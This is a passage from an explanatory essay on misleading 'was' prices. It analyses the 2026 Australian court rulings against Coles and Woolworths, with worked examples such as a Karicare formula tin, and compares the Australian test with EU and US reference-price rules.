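A false former price does the most harm when buyers can't judge the quality of the product. In Armstrong and Chen's model, it doesn't affect the early buyers, because they can see what the product is worth.

An advertised former price also works better on things people rarely buy. Oxera's *When does a discount become deceptive?* (2026) notes that regular buyers of a product are likely to know its value, and that constant discounts may teach people to ignore them. Someone who buys the same coffee every week will notice that it never costs the "was" price. Few people buy mattresses often enough to notice. In April 2026, an Australian court ordered the mattress seller Emma Sleep to pay A$15 million over misleading reference prices.

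The seller also benefits if buyers can't check the former price. A shopper who visits once sees only today's price tag. Consumers' Checkbook had to track 25 large retailers for six months to establish that customers rarely paid the "regular" prices at most of them. Websites that record past prices let buyers check for themselves, and would also expose the trick with the vacuum cleaners. Competition alone doesn't seem to prevent false former prices. Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe (2023), in *The Power of Revealing True Prices*, write that these prices have spread in the United States over the past fifty years even though competition among retailers has increased.

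Finally, an inflated former price misleads only buyers who don't know how much the seller has inflated it. If every shop doubled its former prices, shoppers could halve them and lose nothing, like the heir who subtracts the dealer's usual markup. But one shop may double them while another adds a tenth and a third tells the truth. A shopper who halves every former price will undervalue the honest shop's goods, and one who believes them all will overpay at the first shop. Shoppers who can't tell the shops apart are safer ignoring the former price and comparing today's price with what other shops charge for something similar.

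## Supermarket discounts in court: Coles and Woolworths

A shop can also mislead people with a former price that it actually charged. If it sells a tin of baby formula for $18 for two years and then for $24 for three weeks, a ticket reading "was $24, now $21" is accurate, but most shoppers would think $24 was the usual price. In 2026, an Australian judge examined 26 tickets like this from the country's two largest supermarket chains and found 25 of them misleading.

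### Three prices

The first judgment concerned Coles's "Down Down" promotion, which used red tickets to offer everyday products at a reduced price for at least twelve weeks. In September 2024, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Coles over 245 products it sold between February 2022 and May 2023. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Coles Supermarkets Australia Pty Ltd*, the judge, O'Bryan (2026), describes the pattern the regulator alleged.

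Coles had sold each product at one price for a long time, often on a Down Down ticket. It then raised the price, usually for about four weeks, before putting the product on a new Down Down ticket that compared the promoted price with the temporary higher price. This happened 255 times, more than once for some products. The promoted price was higher than the price before the increase in 249 cases and the same in the other six.

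The trial covered a sample of 12 products with 14 price tickets. One product was a 900-gram tin of Karicare formula for babies aged six to twelve months. Prices are in Australian dollars.

| Dates | Price | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 or earlier, to 5 March 2023 | $18 | Down Down |
| 6 to 28 March 2023 (23 days) | $24 | Plain white |
| From 29 March 2023 | $21 | Down Down, "was $24 Mar 2023" |

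In December 2022, the supplier, Danone, asked Coles to pay more for the formula. In January, Danone proposed a shelf price of $24 for four weeks and $21 for the next 48. Coles accepted the increase on 3 March, and Danone sent a form that labelled the weeks at $24 a "Price Establishment Period". Coles sold 8,573 tins at $24, about 373 a day, and then about 420 a day at $21. The red ticket showed the $21 price as a $3 saving, although it was $3 more than the tin had cost at the start of the month.

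### What the judge decided

The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what shoppers would understand from a ticket. The regulator argued that shoppers would take the "was" price to be one that Coles had ordinarily charged for a reasonable period. Coles replied that nobody analyses a grocery ticket like that. In its view, the ticket conveyed only that the price was lower than the last undiscounted price, which was true.

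O'Bryan largely agreed with Coles about how people shop. They are often in a hurry, have many things to buy, and respond to what an earlier judgment called "an intuitive sense of attraction". The vast majority would have no conscious belief about how long the earlier price had lasted. But they would believe that the discount was genuine, and a genuine discount implies that the shop ordinarily charged the earlier price for a reasonable period. Shoppers can rely on that assumption without having thought about it.

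To decide whether the discounts were genuine, the judge considered why Coles had raised each price, how high it had set the new one, how much it had sold at that price, and for how long. Most of these factors favoured Coles. The increases followed higher supplier costs, the higher prices usually matched the suppliers' recommended retail prices, and Coles had sold the products in commercial quantities. He found that Coles had not chosen artificially high "was" prices to make the discounts look bigger.

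The only thing that counted against Coles was how long it had charged the earlier prices. The judge concluded that an ordinary shopper who knew how long the earlier price had applied would accept the discount as genuine after twelve weeks, but not after a materially shorter period. Karicare had cost $24 for 23 days. Even the longest period in the sample was too short, at 40 days for a Nature's Gift dog food that rose from $3.50 to $5.50 before Coles promoted it at $4.00. He found 13 of the 14 tickets misleading.

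The judge cleared one ticket, a later one for the same dog food. Coles had raised the price from $4.00 to $6.00 for a week, then promoted it at $4.50 on a Down Down ticket that showed no "was" price. Shoppers could therefore conclude only that Coles was promoting $4.50 as a low price, which the judge thought was substantially correct.

He also rejected the regulator's argument that Coles had told shoppers prices were down when they were up. The tickets compared the promoted price only with the "was" price. If Coles had sold Karicare at $24 for twelve weeks, it could have advertised $21 as a discount even though the tin had cost $18 three months earlier. He also didn't accept that shoppers' ignorance of supplier costs made those costs irrelevant, since whether a discount is genuine doesn't depend on what shoppers know.

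### Why twelve weeks?

O'Bryan called the issues "finely balanced" and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the minimum period. He relied partly on how stable packaged grocery prices were. Apart from short specials, Coles usually kept them the same for months, and the old prices of the 245 products had typically lasted six to twelve months. In a market where prices change every day, a few weeks might be long enough.

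The judge also relied on Coles's own rules. In January 2022, these required a product whose cost had risen to stay at its higher price for twelve weeks before it could return to Down Down. In March, Coles reduced this to four weeks because its managers believed Woolworths was waiting only four. The judge gave the later rule less weight because he thought competition had probably caused a "race to the bottom" in complying with the law.

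At least one senior manager at Coles had doubts about the shorter period. In February 2023, the head of its pricing team wrote to a colleague about advertising a product as "was $31.50 now $22.50" when it had cost $21.50 four weeks earlier. The rules allowed this, he wrote, but it was "not in the spirit" of the promotion, and a customer had already complained.

Using a company's own rules as evidence may discourage other companies from writing strict ones. The rules also don't directly measure what shoppers think. An experiment could measure this by showing people price histories of different lengths and asking which discounts seem genuine. But the judge didn't need such evidence, because Australian courts decide for themselves whether conduct is likely to mislead an ordinary person, without requiring proof that it deceived anyone.

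Judges had considered the question before. In a 2008 case about jewellery catalogues, one suggested that two months at the "was" price would have been enough. In 2020, another ruled against the online shop Kogan, which had raised the prices of hundreds of products the day before offering a 10% discount code. Neither case set a clear minimum period for supermarkets, and in its guide for businesses the regulator advised only that a reasonable period varies with the product and the market. Coles therefore had to guess how long was reasonable, although its earlier rule would have kept it within the law.

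Another reason to require a long period is that people buy some products infrequently. The court heard that shoppers may buy deodorant only once every two or three months. Coles sold a Rexona deodorant for $5.00, then for $6.50 for 30 days, and then advertised it at $6.00. Someone who buys deodorant every ten weeks has a 43% chance of buying it during those 30 days. Most such buyers would have paid $5.00 last time and first seen $6.50 as the "was" price. If the higher price had lasted twelve weeks, all of them would have seen it before the discount.

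### A true number that people misread

The $24 price for Karicare contained information, because the supplier recommended it after its costs rose and thousands of people paid it. But shoppers use a "was" price to estimate the usual price, and $24 was a poor estimate.

Over the twelve months before the red ticket appeared, the average shelf price was about $18.38. The "was" price of $24 overstated the usual price by $5.62, and even the promoted price of $21 was 14% above the average. The "was" price was also a poor guide to the coming year. Under the plan that Danone proposed in January, the average price over 52 weeks would be $21.23, so buying at $21 would save about 23 cents rather than $3. A parent who stocked up in case the price went back to $24 would have gained nothing if Coles kept it at $21.

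A shopper who knew all this could correct for it, as the heir does by subtracting the antique dealer's usual markup. But the ticket looked the same whether the higher price had lasted 23 days or a year. Coles had told the regulator that it alerted customers to when the product was last on sale at the higher price. That was correct, but the date on the ticket, "Mar 2023", didn't show when the higher price began.

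Shoppers reasonably took $24 to be the usual price. Coles normally kept its prices for months, so the last price before a discount would usually have been the usual one. Like the estate agents in Tucson, shoppers had no reason to think that this price differed from others of its kind.

Coles's managers also expected the tickets to work. Coles set the shelf price of its own-brand quince paste without any supplier's involvement. The paste had been selling for $3.00, and after a small rise in cost, the manager responsible wanted to charge $3.15. He agreed in court that he could have done so immediately with an "Every Day" ticket, which shows a low price without a former one. Instead, Coles charged $4.50 for 28 days and then advertised $3.15, which was 5% more than the earlier $3.00, as a 30% discount from $4.50.

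The manager thought that Down Down tickets increased sales because they conveyed a discount and were larger. This fits the evidence that reference prices raise sales, but we can't tell from Coles's records how much the "was" price contributed, because the actual price fell at the same time. Sales of the quince paste rose from 114 a day at $4.50 to 258 at $3.15, but sales of a nutritional yeast fell from 189 a day to 119 after Coles cut its price from $19.00 to $16.50 and gave it a red ticket.

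The quince paste is also the weakest example of an ordinary commercial price. O'Bryan noted that the profit margin at $4.50 was comparatively high and that few people bought it, but Coles had charged $4.50 for about nine months in 2021. He did not decide whether $4.50 was an ordinary commercial price, because 28 days was too short in any case.

### The Woolworths judgment

On 4 December 2026, the same judge ruled against Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, over a similar promotion called "Prices Dropped". The regulator's case covered 266 products, including Tim Tam biscuits, pasta and baby food. According to *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next* (Fels, 2026), the court examined 12 of them and found all 12 discounts misleading. Woolworths had raised each price, typically for three or four weeks, then advertised a "dropped" price that was the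 same as the old one or higher.

As in the Coles case, the court found Woolworths' tickets misleading because the chain had not charged the higher prices for a reasonable period. The Federal Court of Australia's official summary gives this reason in almost the same words as its summary of the Coles judgment. The judge considered the price rises commercially reasonable, according to Morningstar's *Woolworths Shares Fall After Court Says It Misled Consumers on Pricing* (2026), and Fels writes that he accepted that the chain had faced real inflationary pressure. Reuters' *Australian supermarket Woolworths misled consumers over discounts, court finds* (2026) describes the regular prices as "artificially high", which suggests that Woolworths had invented or inflated them, but the ruling was narrower than that.

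The second ruling matters partly because Coles had shortened its waiting period to keep up with Woolworths. A shop that waits twelve weeks is at a disadvantage if its main rival can advertise a discount after four. Now that both have lost, neither has much reason to think it can safely go back to four weeks.

The court will decide on penalties in 2027. Fels, a former ACCC chair, expects them to reach hundreds of millions of dollars for each company, since the maximum is $50 million per breach. But Australia raised the maximum from $10 million only in November 2022, after many of the tickets had appeared. As of 4 December 2026, neither company had decided whether to appeal. Woolworths said it was reviewing the judgment and had ended the promotion in 2024.

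Both companies also face class actions (for Woolworths, see Taylor, 2026, *Woolworths faces penalties over misleading discounts*). The Coles class action seeks damages for people who bought the affected products, but it may be hard to work out what each of them lost. A parent who would have paid $21 for Karicare anyway may have lost nothing, whereas one who would otherwise have bought a cheaper brand lost the difference in price.

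### Could the rulings keep prices high for longer?

If a shop must charge the higher price for twelve weeks before it can advertise a discount, it may keep the price high for all twelve weeks. Coles made this argument to the regulator in 2024, saying that under its own twelve-week rule, shoppers had to pay the higher price for two months longer than at competing stores, at a time when many were already short of money.

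Under the judge's test, Karicare would have stayed at $24 a tin for 84 days instead of 23 days. At 373 tins a day, shoppers would have bought about 22,750 tins in the extra 61 days and paid about $68,000 more than at $21 a tin.

But a shop can cut its price at any time, as long as it doesn't advertise the cut as a discount from a price that hardly anyone has had time to see. Coles could have sold Karicare for $21 from 6 March on a plain ticket. In some cases, a supermarket charged the higher price because it wanted to advertise a discount. Unilever, which supplies Rexona, had proposed an Every Day price of $6.00 from the start. After seeing that Woolworths was charging $6.50, Coles decided to do the same for 30 days and then use a Down Down ticket. It sold 9,727 cans in that time, so shoppers paid about $4,900 more than they would have at $6.00.

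Suppliers may not always pay for a price cut that shoppers can't see. A Coles manager testified that the biscuit maker Arnott's would not support a flat price of $5.50 for its boxes of Shapes crackers. Arnott's thought they were worth $6.50 and offered money for a promotional discount. But Unilever and the supplier of Nature's Gift were willing to help fund Every Day prices. Every Day tickets also have a disadvantage for Coles, because its rules don't allow further specials on those products.

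Whether a longer wait would deter shops depends on how much profit they would lose. The judge compared Coles's daily gross profit at the higher and promoted prices for several products. Coles earned less at the higher price on a Pedigree dog food, the Arnott's crackers, a yoghurt and a butter, so it would have had good reason to avoid twelve weeks at that price. But it earned more at the higher price on the nutritional yeast and, on both occasions, on Viva paper towels. For products like these, a twelve-week rule could well lead shops to charge the higher price for the full twelve weeks.

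Competition limits this somewhat. When Coles raised the price of Nature's Gift to $6.00 in 2023, it learned the next day that Woolworths was charging $4.50, and the Coles manager immediately wanted to cut the price. The danger is greater if both chains wait, since together they make about two-thirds of Australia's supermarket sales. It is too early to know whether they will wait. Fels has the impression that both have changed their marketing considerably because of the cases, but he doesn't say what has happened to prices.

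### The same tin in Europe and the United States

The European Union sets a minimum period in days rather than requiring a reasonable one. Since May 2022, its Price Indication Directive has required shops that announce a price reduction to show the lowest price they charged in at least the previous 30 days. Member countries can make exceptions for some products, such as food that spoils quickly.

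Some shops printed the lowest price of the last 30 days in small type but calculated the discount from a higher one. In October 2022, the German supermarket Aldi Süd advertised bananas for €1.29, with €1.69 crossed out and a claim of 23% off. The small print gave the 30-day lowest price as €1.29, so the bananas had sold for the same price within the past month. In September 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that shops must calculate any advertised reduction from the 30-day lowest price, not just mention that price in the advertisement.

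Under this rule, Coles could not have advertised its Karicare discount. The tin still cost $18 on 27 February 2023, the first of the 30 days before 29 March, so the $21 price was not a reduction.

US federal law sets no fixed period for which a shop must have offered a product at its former price. The Federal Trade Commission's Guides Against Deceptive Pricing, which date from 1964, explain how the agency interprets the general ban on deceptive practices. Under the guides, a shop may advertise a former price if it openly offered the product at that price, in good faith and in the regular course of business, for a reasonably substantial time. It must not have set that price to create a false comparison. The guides give the example of a shop that usually sells a pen for $7.50, charges $10 for a few days, and then advertises the pen as a bargain at $7.50.

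Karicare is a less clear case under the American guides. Coles raised the price after its costs went up and sold thousands of tins, unlike the shop in the example, which expects to sell few or no pens at $10. But Coles and Danone had planned the $21 price before the first tin sold for $24, and they kept the higher price for less than the four weeks Coles's own rules required. Even if an American court agreed with O'Bryan that a temporary price is not necessarily artificial, it would still have to decide whether 23 days is "reasonably substantial".

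| Rule | "Was $24, now $21" on 29 March 2023 | First day Coles could use the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, by the judge's twelve-week test | Misleading | 29 May |
| European Union, lowest price in 30 days | Not allowed | 5 April |
| United States, federal guides | Unclear | No fixed date |

Of the 13 Coles tickets that the judge found misleading, 11 would also have broken the European rule, because Coles had charged the promoted price or less within the previous 30 days. The exceptions are the Rexona deodorant, which had cost $6.50 for exactly 30 days, and the Nature's Gift dog food, which had cost $5.50 for 40 days. European regulators could still have challenged those two tickets under the EU's general ban on misleading practices.

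A fixed period is easy for shops to follow and for regulators to check, but a shop can plan around it by raising a price for 30 days and advertising a discount on the 31st. The European rule can also block an honest discount. Suppose a shop has charged $24 for a year, apart from one week at $20 three weeks ago. If it now cuts the price to $21, it can't advertise a reduction, even though $21 is $3 below its usual price.

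For shoppers, though, the 30-day lowest price has an advantage over an ordinary "was" price because it can't be higher than the usual price of the past month. It may be lower, so anyone who treats it as the usual price will tend to underestimate the saving rather than overestimate it. Under the American guides and the Australian test, the "was" price is meant to be close to the usual one. That is more informative when shops comply, but a shopper in the shop can't check whether they have.
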